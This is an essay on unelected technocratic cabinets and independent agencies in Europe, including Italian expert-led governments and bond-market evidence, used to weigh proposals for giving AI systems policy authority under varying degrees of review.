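# What unelected technocratic governments reveal about handing policy authority to AI

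## Expert cabinets, independent agencies and the proposal to give AI similar authority

In a parliamentary democracy, voters elect a parliament, which puts a government in office and can vote it out. The government makes policy with the help of a permanent civil service. Elected politicians have often handed parts of this work to people who never stood for election. In a crisis, they have sometimes let an economist or a central banker form a cabinet for a year or so. They have also set up lasting bodies, such as central banks and regulators, and shielded their heads from dismissal. Political scientists call this delegation, meaning that a principal with the authority to make a decision lets a delegate make it instead.

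Some writers now take seriously the idea of giving similar authority to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (Sætra, 2020) concludes that if AI systems became good enough at forming policy, a technocracy of AI might in theory offer better means of participation, more legitimacy and more efficient government. In a later podcast interview, Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, Sætra said that democracies always contain some technocracy and advised against going "all out". Unelected experts have held public authority for decades, so the proposal can be compared with them.

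### Who counts as a technocrat

Journalists use the word loosely. Alexiadou, in *Technocratic Government and Economic Policy*, notes that people have applied it even to Hillary Clinton, a party politician who had won election to the Senate. A much narrower meaning comes from McDonnell and Valbruzzi (2014), in *Defining and classifying technocrat-led and technocratic governments*, who wanted to count technocrats in office and so needed a test. For them a minister or prime minister is a technocrat if three things are true on the day of appointment:

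1. The person has never held public office under a party's banner.
2. The person is not a formal member of any party.
3. The person has a reputation for expertise that does not come from party politics and that bears directly on the job.

A technopol has a technocrat's training but also a party career. Alexiadou explains why this matters using Alesina and Tabellini's formula y = η + a, in which y is a policymaker's effectiveness in carrying out a reform, η is ability and a is effort. If a technopol and a technocrat with the same doctorate each serve as finance minister and must cut pensions, their ability is equal but their effort may differ. The technopol hopes to lead the party one day and may put little effort into something voters hate. The technocrat has no seat to lose and so risks less by pushing the cut through. Alexiadou adds that technocrats need not be more effective overall, because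 political experience and standing in a party also help a minister to get things done. Evidence is needed to determine which advantage is larger.

Aart Jan de Geus, the Dutch employment minister in the early 2000s, fits the definition. De Geus had been vice-president of a Christian trade union and was neither a party member nor a member of parliament. The Christian Democrat prime minister chose De Geus to carry out a reform of disability benefits that the party's older generation disliked. In an interview with Alexiadou, De Geus recalled starting with "a blank notebook", meaning no obligations to anyone in politics. That independence did not make De Geus neutral. Dutch unions found the reforms too market-friendly, while many ministers from the more right-wing liberal party wanted to go further. Alexiadou expects that most technocrats in finance ministries are not neutral either, since they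 come mainly from banking, finance and economics and bring the policy preferences of those professions with them.

The definition excludes career civil servants, even expert ones, because they hold permanent posts beneath a minister. It also excludes expert advisers, who recommend policies but don't decide on them. Ministers whom presidents appoint from outside the parties for their personal loyalty are not technocrats either. Vittori et al. (2023) distinguish technocrats from other political outsiders by whether the minister's expertise matches the portfolio.

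Pastorella (2016) criticises the test in *Technocratic Governments*, a doctoral thesis on European cases, arguing that technocrats are often less independent of parties than they claim. Some members of Jan Fischer's 2009 Czech government resigned from their parties to join it. Others developed political ambitions in office. Fischer and the Romanian prime minister Mugur Isărescu both ran for president afterwards and lost. This is a serious objection to the view that technocrats act boldly because they never have to face voters, since a prime minister who is already thinking about the next election is not free of electoral pressure, even after entering office as a nonpartisan expert.

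### Temporary cabinets and permanent agencies

A cabinet led by a technocrat can still be made up mostly of party politicians. In November 2011, during the euro area's debt crisis, Lucas Papademos became prime minister of Greece and Mario Monti of Italy. The press treated them as a pair, but *The rise of governments led by technocrats in Europe illustrates the failure* (McDonnell, 2013) pointed out that their governments were very different. Twelve of Papademos's 18 ministers had served in the previous Socialist government, while Monti's cabinet had no party members. Monti's was therefore a technocratic cabinet, in which the prime minister and most ministers are technocrats. Papademos's is better called a technocrat-led cabinet, in which a technocrat leads party politicians. Mario Draghi led another technocrat-led cabinet in Italy a decade later.

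A technocratic government's powers matter as well as its membership. Many technocrats have headed caretaker governments, which keep the administration running until the next election and are not supposed to change much. McDonnell and Valbruzzi found 24 technocrat-led governments in 27 European Union democracies between the end of the Second World War and June 2013. Almost half were caretakers. Only six combined a majority of technocrats with the power to change the status quo, and three of those six were in the final decade of the period. Pastorella counts 36 governments by 2015, partly because her list runs more than two years longer and partly because she follows national specialists on a few disputed prime ministers. She also thinks that a technocratic prime minister is enough to make a government technocratic, since voters and the media take their cue from the prime minister. The stricter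 count is more useful for judging what experts achieve when politicians let them govern, but it provides only six cases.

Independent agencies are far more common than expert cabinets. They are public bodies that decide policy within a legal mandate, and elected politicians cannot dismiss their heads at will. Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002), in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, use a wider category that also includes courts and the European Commission. It covers bodies that have their own grant of specialised public authority and that voters do not elect and elected officials do not manage directly. The European Central Bank is the standard example. Governments wrote its task of maintaining price stability into a treaty and let the bank decide how to carry it out. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*,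 judged it better insulated from elected politicians than any national central bank had ever been, including the German Bundesbank.

Cabinets and agencies occupy different places in what political scientists call the chain of delegation. The comparative volume *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, which Strøm, Müller and Bergman edited in 2003, covers 17 West European countries and divides the chain into four steps: from voters to members of parliament, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, from the cabinet as a whole to individual ministers, and from ministers to civil servants. Accountability is meant to run in the opposite direction, with civil servants answering to ministers, ministers to parliament, and members of parliament to voters.

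Parliament still chooses whether to support a technocratic cabinet, but its members offered no programme to voters and need not offer one next time. Some scholars say this breaks the chain of delegation from voters through parliament to cabinet. Pastorella (2016), in *Technocratic Governments in Europe*, replies that these cabinets, like any other, need the confidence of parliament and fall if they lose it, and that voters in most European democracies do not directly choose their ministers anyway. She adds that voters seem to punish the parties that support technocrats, which would mean that they still know whom to hold responsible. Her constitutional argument is convincing, but her electoral argument is more tentative because, as she concedes, nobody has gathered systematic evidence for it.

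Strøm (2000), in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, argues that parliamentary systems are better at keeping unsuitable people out of office than at controlling them once they are in. Parties do much of that screening over long careers. A technocrat has not gone through it, so even with a confidence vote, parliament has to rely on a professional reputation instead.

Parliament sets an independent agency's purpose and powers by law, and the minister can no longer simply tell it what to do. This makes the agency less directly accountable to elected politicians, but in most countries they keep ultimate control. Scharpf notes that an ordinary law can reverse a national agency's choices or end its independence if a political majority objects strongly enough for long enough. The European Central Bank is the exception, because its mandate is set by a treaty and every member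 state would have to ratify an amendment.

### Three kinds of legitimacy

Scharpf treats legitimacy as whatever makes people feel obliged to obey decisions they dislike, even when they could get away with disobeying. He distinguishes two grounds for it. Input legitimacy is acceptance of a decision because those affected had a say in who made it or how. Output legitimacy is acceptance because the results are good. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, acceptance because the process between input and output was open, fair and accountable.

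Suppose the residents of a town vote on designs for a new bridge and pick a cheap one, which cracks in its second winter. Their decision had input legitimacy because they made it themselves, but very little output legitimacy because the bridge failed. In the next town, an engineer chooses the design without asking anybody, and the bridge carries traffic for fifty years. The result is good, but the residents had no say. Then a newspaper reveals that the engineer gave the contract to a cousin. The bridge is still sound, but residents who were content to leave bridges to the engineer may no longer be, because the process was corrupt.

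The European Commission under Jacques Santer resigned in 1999 over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting. Schmidt (2019), in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?*, observes that the scandal overshadowed the Commission's achievements, including its work on EU enlargement, and gave an argument to people who already thought the Union undemocratic.

Schmidt concludes from such cases that, in general, good results may make up for a lack of participation, and participation may make up for poor results. A good process can't make up for a lack of either, although a bad one can damage both. Scharpf denies that, within a national democracy, good results can fully make up for a lack of participation, or the reverse. The disagreement matters a great deal for government by experts, which is usually defended on its results. Scharpf also holds that the need for legitimacy grows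 with the stakes. A policy that affects life, liberty or property, or that offends deeply held values, needs a stronger justification than one that leaves nearly everyone better off. On that view, people might accept an agency setting product standards but still object to unelected ministers cutting their pensions.

### Three roles for an AI system

"Giving authority to AI" can mean at least three things, as the setting of interest rates shows. An AI system might advise officials, forecasting inflation and recommending a rate to the central bank's governing committee, which remains free to choose another. It might decide within a mandate subject to review, setting the rate itself under a law that fixes the inflation target and lets a committee or a court overturn the result. Or it might decide without review, setting a rate that no person or institution has the power to change.

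Governments already commonly use AI as an adviser. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) report in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that AI helps governments to allocate resources and increasingly informs the decisions of courts, bureaucracies and electoral systems. This transfers no authority to AI as long as officials make the decisions themselves. An official who approves every recommendation without reading it still has formal authority but is no longer making the decision.

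An AI system that decides within a mandate would be in roughly the position of an independent agency. Caputo (2025) draws on this similarity in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, which concerns the use of AI systems to govern other AI systems, but the reasoning also applies to public policy in general. Agencies know more about their fields than the legislatures that create them and the courts that oversee them, and they may drift from their original goals. Administrative law developed in response, with rules on when a legislature may delegate, what it may delegate, and which procedures keep an agency to its purpose. Caputo proposes to adapt these rules to AI. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) gives a reason to think such rules are necessary. Older software carried out instructions fixed in advance, whereas an AI system exercises discretion, so anyone who delegates a task to it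 also delegates judgement.

Thatcher and Stone Sweet measure how much judgement a delegate holds by its "zone of discretion", the powers that the principal grants minus the controls that the principal keeps. An adviser has almost no discretion, while an agency has substantial but limited discretion. When almost no controls remain, they follow the political scientist Giandomenico Majone in calling the delegate a trustee, who may end up governing the people who delegated the power. An AI system that decided without review would be a trustee in this sense. Philosophers who discuss rule by algorithms, or "algocracy", mostly have something like this in mind, and *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* begins from the common intuition that such rule would be illegitimate. The philosopher John Danaher traces the illegitimacy to opacity, because citizens cannot follow how the system reaches its decisions.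 *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that this is too simple, because opaque government is illegitimate only when it leads to violations of what the public is owed.

### The inference from experts to AI

With these terms in place, the argument from unelected experts to AI needs four premises:

1. Experts whom politicians had freed from elections made reforms that elected governments could not make.
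2. The experts' knowledge and their insulation from elections explain why they succeeded.
3. AI systems have, or soon will have, more of both than any human expert.
4. Governments can manage the costs in legitimacy.

If all four conditions hold, governments that hand policy authority to AI systems can expect reforms that elected politicians would not have delivered, with drawbacks that their citizens will accept.

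"Could not" in premise 1 is a stronger claim than "did not", and testing it requires looking at elected governments that faced similar trouble. Premise 2 holds only if the experts' knowledge and insulation caused the results, rather than the crisis that brought them in or the parliament that voted for their bills. Premise 3 extends the argument from people to machines, which works only if "expertise" and "insulation" mean the same thing for both. Premise 4 depends on which kind of legitimacy is lacking, because a government that lacks input legitimacy cannot gain it by publishing more documents.

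The conclusion also doesn't specify whether anyone could overrule the AI system. Parliament can vote a technocratic cabinet out at any time, and in most countries it can rewrite an agency's mandate, so almost all the human examples are delegates whom somebody could still overrule. A reader might therefore accept the argument only for an AI system whose decisions are subject to review.

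## Why elected politicians appoint experts and what lenders infer from it

Elected politicians can always refuse to appoint a technocrat, and they usually do. Parties compete for office, and the posts they want most are usually prime minister and finance minister. When they give either post to someone without a party career, they voluntarily give up power, so their reasons need explaining. Those reasons also matter for judging what technocrats achieve, because the results may owe as much to the crisis that led to their appointment as to their own work.

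### When parties give up the prime minister's office

Wratil and Pastorella (2018), in *Dodging the bullet*, studied 469 government formations in 29 European democracies between 1977 and 2013. They found that recessions and political scandals were the main drivers of technocratic prime ministers' appointments. In a version of the analysis in Pastorella's thesis, technocrats headed only 26 of 473 cabinets, or 5.5%. For an average cabinet, a scandal since the previous appointment raised the predicted probability of a technocratic prime minister by about 8 percentage points, and a recession raised it by about 5. The estimated effect was far larger in a few cases. Lamberto Dini became Italian prime minister in 1995 after the "clean hands" corruption scandal had discredited the governing parties, and that scandal is estimated to have raised the probability by 40 points.

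Of these 26 governments, 21 replaced a cabinet that had fallen in the middle of a parliamentary term, and five directly followed an election. After an election, parties want to govern and usually have the seats to do it. When a cabinet collapses mid-term, the alternative to a technocrat is often an early election, which is unattractive to parties that have just been publicly caught in a scandal. A technocratic government is also more likely soon after another one, with a predicted probability of about 23% immediately afterwards and below 10% after three party cabinets in a row. Pastorella suggests that politicians get used to the arrangement, though lasting differences between countries could produce the same pattern.

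The president's powers, the number of parties in parliament and the ideological distance between those parties had no detectable effect. With only 26 cases, that is weak evidence that they don't matter. Pastorella also warns that something else might cause both the crises and the appointments. For example, a decaying party system could produce corruption scandals and leave parliament unable to agree on a leader.

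The euro area's debt crisis only partly fits the general pattern. In *From Crisis to Technocracy*, Comedini (2025) looked at the twelve countries that used the euro in 2006 and followed them until 2015. Only Greece, Italy and Portugal had a technocrat as prime minister or finance minister, none of them before 2011, and these were also the countries with the heaviest lasting debts. Their parliaments were among the least fragmented of the twelve, while Belgium, Finland and the Netherlands had much more fragmented parliaments and made no such appointments. Comedini's regression finds that debt predicts the appointments well, but it covers only the three countries that made them, so it cannot show what set those countries apart from the other nine. Economic distress alone does not seem to explain the appointments either, since Comedini counts Ireland and Spain among the countries that the crisis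 hit hardest, and both got through it with party politicians in charge.

Technocrats have also become more common in ordinary party governments. *Technocratic Ministers in Office in European Countries (2000–2020)* (Vittori, Pilet and colleagues, 2023) covers 7,035 ministerial appointments in 31 countries. Technocrats made up 9.5% of ministers in the 2000s and 14.2% in the 2010s. Their share roughly doubled in Southern Europe and fell in Northern Europe. Bond markets cannot be the whole reason, because most of these ministers did not handle public borrowing. Justice and health each had slightly more technocrats than finance did, and only 19 of the 845 technocrats served as prime minister.

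In *Exploring the Causes of Technocratic Minister Appointments in Europe*, Pilet, Puleo and Vittori (2023) tested economic explanations on an updated version of these data, excluding caretaker and technocrat-led cabinets. Neither economic growth nor unemployment in the previous year predicted how many technocrats a party government contained. The strongest predictor was the weight of populist parties. They estimated that a cabinet resting entirely on populist parties would have a share of technocrats about 27 percentage points higher than one without populist parties. They could only speculate that populist parties may lack experienced people or may want to reassure partners who doubt that they can govern. Economic crisis therefore seems to be a much better explanation for why technocrats come to lead governments than for why more of them have joined governments led by politicians.

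### Letting outsiders take the blame

A party that leads a government normally gains the advantages of office and the chance to carry out its programme. Wratil and Pastorella argue that a severe crisis reduces both. Whoever governs will lose votes, and lenders' demands for cuts leave little room for any party's programme. A party may then prefer to let a technocrat lead the government while it offers support from parliament, a strategy political scientists call blame avoidance. The party can still vote on each bill, but the technocrat has to propose pension cuts and defend them on television.

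The arrangement works better if the other large parties join in, since a rival left outside could campaign against the cuts. Pastorella gives this as one reason technocratic governments often have broad majorities and call themselves governments of national unity. A harsher article in Prospect argues that Italian politicians repeatedly turn to technocrats to "duck controversial decisions", leaving power with people who owe voters nothing and will probably never face them in an election.

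There is some direct testimony about the motive. In 2011, Italian opposition members of parliament admitted in private that they would rather let Monti impose the unpopular measures before the next election, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Commitment or Expertise?* (Alexiadou and Gunaydin). George Papaconstantinou, Greek finance minister at the start of the debt crisis, later wrote that it was "clearly erasing political careers". Such testimony is valuable because the statistics cannot show whether parties turn to a technocrat in a recession to escape blame, to get competent help, or because foreign lenders insist.

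Voters may still blame the politicians who appoint a technocrat. The Romanian prime minister Emil Boc appointed a technocrat, Sebastian Vlădescu, as finance minister to negotiate a loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Vlădescu oversaw cuts of 25% to public pay and 15% to benefits, and a rise in value-added tax. Less than a year after the appointment, the cabinet had become so unpopular that Boc dismissed Vlădescu and four other ministers. Dismissing Vlădescu may have been a second attempt to shift the blame, after appointing him had failed to protect the government.

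### Commitment or expertise

A government in a debt crisis might want an economist at the finance ministry because the problems are technically difficult. It might also want somebody who will go through with the cuts. Both motives can lead to the same appointment, so counting technocrats doesn't distinguish them. Alexiadou and Gunaydin used the way countries elect their parliaments as an indirect test.

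In a closed-list system such as Spain's, a party ranks its own candidates and voters choose only between parties. A minister who carries out an unpopular budget can hope that the party leader will reward this loyalty with a safe place on the list. In an open-list system such as Greece's, voters also choose between candidates of the same party. A minister who cuts pensions can lose a seat to a colleague who complained about the cuts, and the more seats a district has, the more such colleagues there are. If prime ministers appoint technocrats for their expertise, these rules should make no difference. If they fear that their own politicians will avoid unpopular measures, they should rely on technocrats most where politicians depend most on personal votes. Open lists could also have had the opposite effect, because prime ministers may need a senior party politician to keep rebellious members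 of parliament in line.

The data cover finance ministers in 13 West European countries from 1980 to 2014, with one observation per country per year. During the crisis that began in 2008, the odds of having a technocrat in the post were six to eight times higher than in stable times, and the odds of having a senior party figure were about six times higher. The odds of having an economic expert of any kind did not detectably rise, which fits poorly with the view that governments were looking for knowledge.

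The crisis's effect varied widely with the electoral system. Where voters could not choose between candidates, the crisis made the odds of appointing a finance minister with long cabinet experience about seven times higher. Alexiadou and Gunaydin scored each country from 0 to 20 for how far its elections depended on personal votes. Each additional point weakened the crisis's effect on the odds of an experienced minister by about a quarter and strengthened its effect on the odds of a technocrat by about a quarter. Spain's incoming prime minister in 2011, Mariano Rajoy, gave the treasury to Cristóbal Montoro, an economist and former finance minister from his own party. In Greece the following year, Antonis Samaras chose Yannis Stournaras, an economics professor who had never held elected office. The Wall Street Journal described the post as "a job no one wanted", though Samaras's party had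 plenty of politicians.

Technocrats were more common when the prime minister's own party controlled the finance ministry. This is evidence against another possible motive for appointing them, which is that coalition partners settle for a neutral outsider when they cannot agree on a politician.

This clever design makes commitment a more convincing motive than expertise, but it rests on 13 countries and a rough measure of crisis. Alexiadou and Gunaydin treat the years after 2008 as crisis years everywhere, so Norway counts the same as Greece. Greece had both open lists and one of the deepest crises in Europe, so it is hard to tell how much of its behaviour came from the voting rules. They acknowledge that Portugal is an exception, since more than half of its finance ministers have been technocrats even though it has closed lists. The study also examines only what prime ministers hoped for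 and does not measure whether technocrats carried out more reform once in office.

Competence matters more in the formal model in *The Political Economy of Technocratic Governments* (Merzoni and Trombetta, 2024). A government and an opposition divide a budget between their own supporters and a public good that benefits everybody. If both sides agree, they can instead hand control to technocrats, who have no supporters to favour. Merzoni and Trombetta prove that this happens only if the technocrats are more competent than the politicians, meaning they can do more with the same budget. Otherwise the elected government has no reason to give up power, because it could propose the same policy itself.

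The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Merzoni and Trombetta use "competence" to mean anything that leaves more to share out, which is much broader than a degree in economics. In an extension of their model, technocrats choose how hard to work, and politicians delegate only if the technocrats make an effort that is a burden to them. That is close to what Alexiadou and Gunaydin mean by commitment.

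### How an appointment can inform lenders

A prime minister can dismiss a finance minister overnight, so it is not obvious why the government's lenders should care who holds the post. *When Technocratic Appointments Signal Credibility* (Alexiadou, Spaniel and Gunaydin, 2021) addresses this question with a signalling model, a game in which one player has private information and can reveal it by making a sacrifice.

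The private information is how much the prime minister cares about repaying the country's debt. A committed prime minister cares a great deal and the other type cares less, but lenders cannot tell which one they face. The game then has three steps:

1. The prime minister appoints either a party politician or a technocrat as finance minister. A party politician brings a political benefit, *p*, which includes loyalty, discipline among members of parliament and jobs for the party's friends. A technocrat brings none of it.
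2. Lenders see the appointment, revise their estimate of how much the government will repay, and set an interest rate. The more repayment they expect, the lower the rate. Financial turmoil, *t*, makes the rate more sensitive to their expectations.
3. The prime minister divides a budget, β, between repaying debt, *x*, and social spending, which gets the rest.

The prime minister's payoff is

*Ip* + (β − *x*)^*f* − α(*D* − *x*).

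Here *I* is 1 if the minister is a party politician and 0 if the minister is a technocrat. The exponent *f* lies between 0 and 1, so each additional unit of social spending is worth less than the one before. *D* is the debt including interest, and α is the weight the prime minister puts on leaving debt unpaid. The committed type has the higher α.

Solving the game starts with the third and last step. The interest rate is already fixed by then, so the prime minister repays until one more unit of repayment is worth exactly the social spending it displaces. That gives *x* = β − (*f*/α)^(1/(1−*f*)), so a higher α means more repayment. The minister's identity does not appear in the formula, so a technocrat in this model has no influence on how much the government repays. Alexiadou and colleagues deliberately left out the minister's own decisions to see whether the appointment could matter without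 them.

Appointing a technocrat can signal commitment because a committed prime minister suffers more from a high interest rate and will give up more to avoid one. Let *s* be the interest that a prime minister saves when lenders believe in the commitment. This saving is worth α*s* to the prime minister, and α is larger for the committed type. If *p*, the political benefit given up by appointing a technocrat, lies between the two types' values of α*s*, only the committed type appoints one, so lenders can tell the types apart.

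Some invented numbers illustrate this. Let the budget and the original debt both be 1, *f* be 1/2, and *p* be 0.3. Let α be 2 for the committed type and 1 for the other. The committed type repays 1 − (0.5/2)² = 0.9375, and the other type repays 1 − (0.5/1)² = 0.75. Suppose lenders charge interest equal to *t* times the shortfall they expect. They then charge 0.0625*t* to a prime minister they believe is committed and 0.25*t* to one they believe is not, so being believed committed saves 0.1875*t*.

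| Turmoil, *t* | Interest saved | Value to the committed type | Value to the other type | Who gains by appointing a technocrat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.094 | 0.188 | 0.094 | Neither |
| 1 | 0.188 | 0.375 | 0.188 | Only the committed type |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.375 | Both, so the signal fails |

In calm conditions the saving is too small to justify passing over a party colleague. At *t* = 1 the saving is worth 0.375 to the committed type, more than the 0.3 it gives up by appointing a technocrat, but only 0.188 to the less committed type. At *t* = 2 borrowing is so expensive that the less committed type would also gain by appointing a technocrat if lenders took every technocrat as proof of commitment. Lenders would realise this and stop treating the appointment as proof.

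Lenders could still learn something from the appointment. If they began by thinking the two types equally likely, the less committed type would imitate the other only a quarter of the time, and lenders who saw a technocrat would put the chance of commitment at 80%. A crisis may also raise *p*, since a loyal finance minister is especially useful when members of parliament are close to revolt. If *p* rose to 0.5 at *t* = 2, imitation would no longer be worthwhile, and appointing a technocrat would again signal commitment.

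Appointing an expert can do a politician considerable political harm. When Samaras appointed Stournaras, most Greek voters and all the governing parties wanted to renegotiate the terms of the country's bailout. Many senior ministers disliked the choice, and a junior minister resigned. During Turkey's financial crisis of 2001, Prime Minister Bülent Ecevit brought in Kemal Derviş from the World Bank to run economic policy. The chief banking regulator, a close ally of Ecevit, resigned within 24 hours, and Derviş later replaced the political appointees who ran the state telephone company. These events gave lenders some evidence that Ecevit would put access to credit ahead of his friends.

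This kind of signal differs from a credible commitment, which is a promise that others believe because breaking it would be impossible or would harm whoever made it. A prime minister who appoints a technocrat remains free to change course. An independent central bank, by contrast, is meant to bind politicians, because the best policy to announce may no longer be the best one to carry out once people have relied on it, a problem known as time inconsistency. Alexiadou and colleagues add that sacking a technocrat would damage a prime minister's reputation with lenders, which would make the signal a partial commitment. Their data are consistent with this. During financial crises, technocratic finance ministers lasted 738 days on average and party politicians 670, whereas in normal times the politicians lasted longer. Vlădescu's dismissal shows that the risk to a prime minister's reputation does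 not always protect a technocrat.

### What happened to government bond yields

To test the model, Alexiadou and colleagues collected data on 283 appointments of finance ministers in 21 European countries between 1991 and 2012. They counted ministers as technocrats if they had never held elected office and either worked as economists or had a doctorate in economics. This definition is looser than McDonnell and Valbruzzi's because it allows party membership.

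They used an event study, which compares what happened after an event with what would probably have happened without it. For each appointment, they used data from 60 to 30 days beforehand to estimate how the country's bond yield, the return lenders demand on its debt, normally moved with the German yield. From this they predicted the yield around the appointment, then averaged the difference between the actual and predicted yields, called the abnormal yield, over a fixed number of days. They then compared appointments within each country, accounting for elections, changes of prime minister, IMF programmes and the state of the economy.

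Outside financial crises, appointing a technocrat made no detectable difference to yields. During crises, abnormal yields were about one percentage point lower over seven days, slightly less than one point lower over six months, and 0.8 points lower on average over a full year. For a government borrowing €10 billion, a one-point reduction saves €100 million a year in interest. The estimate rose to 1.8 points when Alexiadou and colleagues looked only at reshuffles between elections, when lenders had less chance to guess the appointee in advance. Part of the gap between technocrats and politicians arose because yields tended to rise after a crisis government appointed a politician.

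Appointing technopols, the elected politicians with economic training, produced no comparable fall. They had much the same professional background as the technocrats, mostly in universities, so lenders who simply wanted a trained economist should have welcomed both. Alexiadou and colleagues conclude that lenders rewarded distance from elections. One reason, according to the model, is that a prime minister who appoints a technopol still gets a loyal colleague with standing in the party. Lenders can infer little from the appointment because it requires little political sacrifice.

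That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. Every technocrat in the data is an economist by definition, and the study gives no separate result for unelected ministers without economic training. The results suggest that expertise without distance from elections did not reassure lenders, but they cannot show whether distance without expertise would have. Lenders may well have wanted both. The estimate for technopols is also imprecise for crisis years alone. It is a fall of 0.4 points over seven days, but the data are also compatible with a fall as large as the technocrats'.

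The result also depends on a small number of cases, although it holds when Alexiadou and colleagues leave out any single country or use a different list of crises. Only 50 appointments took place in crisis years. About 15% of finance ministers in the whole sample were technocrats, and at that rate 50 appointments would include seven or eight.

A more basic difficulty is that prime ministers choose when to appoint a technocrat. They may do it in the same week as they agree to a loan or announce a budget, and lenders may be reacting to that instead. Controlling for IMF programmes only partly solves this. Yields may also have been unusually high just before the appointment and would have fallen whoever took over. The seven-day result is therefore the most trustworthy, since over a year central banks and foreign governments have time to move yields, as happened under Monti with Italy's bond spread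 (the extra interest Italy paid compared with Germany).

Stournaras's appointment is a cleaner test than most of whether lenders respond to the choice of minister. The Greek election was over and the government had formed when the first choice for finance minister, Vassilis Rapanos, resigned for health reasons. Greek yields fell sharply the day after newspapers reported that Stournaras would replace him, and the ten-year yield fell by nearly another half point when the appointment became official. The timing had little to do with political strategy, which makes it more likely that lenders were responding to the choice of minister. But they could have been responding to what they expected Stournaras to do in office as well as to what the choice revealed about Samaras, and the bond data cannot separate the two. The data also measure only what lenders expected of a government, not whether it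 went on to reform anything.

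## What Italy's expert-led governments passed and what they could not

Italy is the best country for studying what expert-led governments do in office, because it has had four under the same constitution. Carlo Azeglio Ciampi, the governor of the central bank, formed one in 1993, followed by Lamberto Dini in 1995, Mario Monti in 2011 and Mario Draghi in 2021. *Inside Technocracy* (Improta, 2021) examined every Italian government from 1948 to 2021 and found only two in which technocrats held every post, Dini's and Monti's. The other two were technocrat-led but not fully technocratic. Ciampi brought in ministers from the parties, according to GIS Reports' *What can be expected from the Draghi government*, and technocrats made up 37.5% of Draghi's cabinet.

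The governments of the 1990s relied on concertation, the practice of negotiating reforms with trade unions and employers before sending them to parliament. Ciampi agreed a new system of wage bargaining with both groups in 1993, and Dini negotiated a pension reform with the unions in 1995. Monti publicly rejected the method, saying that "the country cannot allow itself concertation". Dini and Monti both led cabinets of experts and both cut pensions, so comparing them gives some idea of how much the method mattered. The comparison is imperfect because the two reforms were sixteen years apart and Monti's crisis was more urgent.

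### From ministry to decree to law

An Italian government can put a reform into force immediately, before parliament votes on it, by issuing a decree that a ministry drafts and the cabinet approves. The decree lapses unless both chambers convert it into law within 60 days. The government can also make the vote a matter of confidence, which cuts off most amendments and means that rejecting the decree brings down the government.

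Monti relied heavily on decrees and confidence votes. Marangoni (2012), in *The Legislative Activity of Technocrats*, counted 58 bills, excluding treaty ratifications, that the government sent to parliament in thirteen months. Thirty-five were decrees, and parliament had converted 33 of them by the time Monti resigned. It had passed only three of the 15 ordinary bills. Unlike the decrees, the ordinary bills had no deadline, and the government fell before parliament reached many of them, so the gap doesn't prove that parliament disliked them. Monti called confidence votes on half of the measures that carried out the government's stated programme, but on only an eighth of the others.

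Party governments use the same tools. In *Technocrats in Government* (2012), Marangoni found that decrees made up 58.5% of Monti's bills in his first eight months and more than 54% of Silvio Berlusconi's at the same stage of the previous government. Monti's advantage was the size of his majority. In the first confidence vote, 556 deputies, or 88% of the chamber, supported his government.

Monti's cabinet issued its emergency budget, known as Save Italy, as a decree on 6 December 2011, twenty days after taking office. Parliament converted it into law sixteen days later in a confidence vote. The budget raised petrol tax by 25%, brought back a tax on people's main homes and cut pensions. By Marangoni's count, Monti had made 27 concrete commitments in his opening speech to parliament, but none concerned welfare. The members who put him in office had heard only a general remark about unfairness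 in the pension system.

Passing a tax was also easier than collecting it. Culpepper (2014), in *The Political Economy of Unmediated Democracy*, reports that Save Italy's levy on expensive cars, boats and aircraft had raised €92 million after eight months, compared with the €387 million the government had predicted.

### Dini's pension reform of 1995

As Berlusconi's treasury minister in 1994, Dini had supported a failed plan to cut pensions, mainly the seniority pensions that let people retire before the normal age once they had paid contributions for long enough. A factory worker who started at 15 could retire at 50. The plan would have cut these pensions by 3% for each year that someone retired early. Baccaro and Locke (1996), in *Public Sector Reform and Union Participation*, describe how the government deliberately excluded the unions. About three million workers went on strike in October,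 one of the coalition parties sided with the opposition on a key amendment, and Berlusconi dropped the main cuts the night before a second general strike. The government resigned a few days later.

As prime minister, Dini negotiated with the unions instead. His labour minister, the labour-law scholar Tiziano Treu, offered them "non-stop meetings". The government and the unions reached an agreement in May 1995 after three months of bargaining, and parliament passed it in August without substantial changes. The main employers' association, Confindustria, had walked out of the talks and refused to sign.

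The new law changed how Italy calculates pensions. Previously a pension depended on a worker's pay late in their career. Under the new rules it depends on contributions over a whole working life, recorded in an account that is only notional, because the money goes straight to current pensioners. Franco, a Bank of Italy economist who later became Draghi's economy minister, sets out the formula. In simplified form it is

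*P* = β × *B*.

The yearly pension *P* is the account balance *B* multiplied by a coefficient β, which rises with retirement age from 4.7% at 57 to 6.1% at 65. An employee's account receives 33% of pay each year and grows in line with the economy. A worker with a balance of €300,000 would receive €14,100 a year by retiring at 57, or €18,300 by retiring at 65 with the same balance. The earlier pension is 23% smaller, or about 3% for each of the eight years. The unions had accepted almost the same penalty they had gone on strike against the previous autumn.

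One explanation is that the unions let their members decide. They held thousands of workplace assemblies and then a binding vote, in which a majority of workers approved the reform. Baccaro (2002), in *The Construction of “Democratic” Corporatism in Italy*, argues that the vote stopped opponents from claiming to speak for the workers, and that the assemblies gave union leaders a chance to change people's minds. Workers at factories in very similar circumstances voted differently depending on how their local representatives had presented the reform, which is good evidence that persuasion mattered.

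But the agreement was also generous to many of the people voting on it. Workers with at least 18 years of contributions kept the old formula, and only people who started work after 1995 came fully under the new one. Franco cites the view that a new formula made the cuts more acceptable because the government did not have to announce lower values for the old one. The unions therefore consented partly because the process was open and partly because the design spared older workers and made younger workers' losses hard to see.

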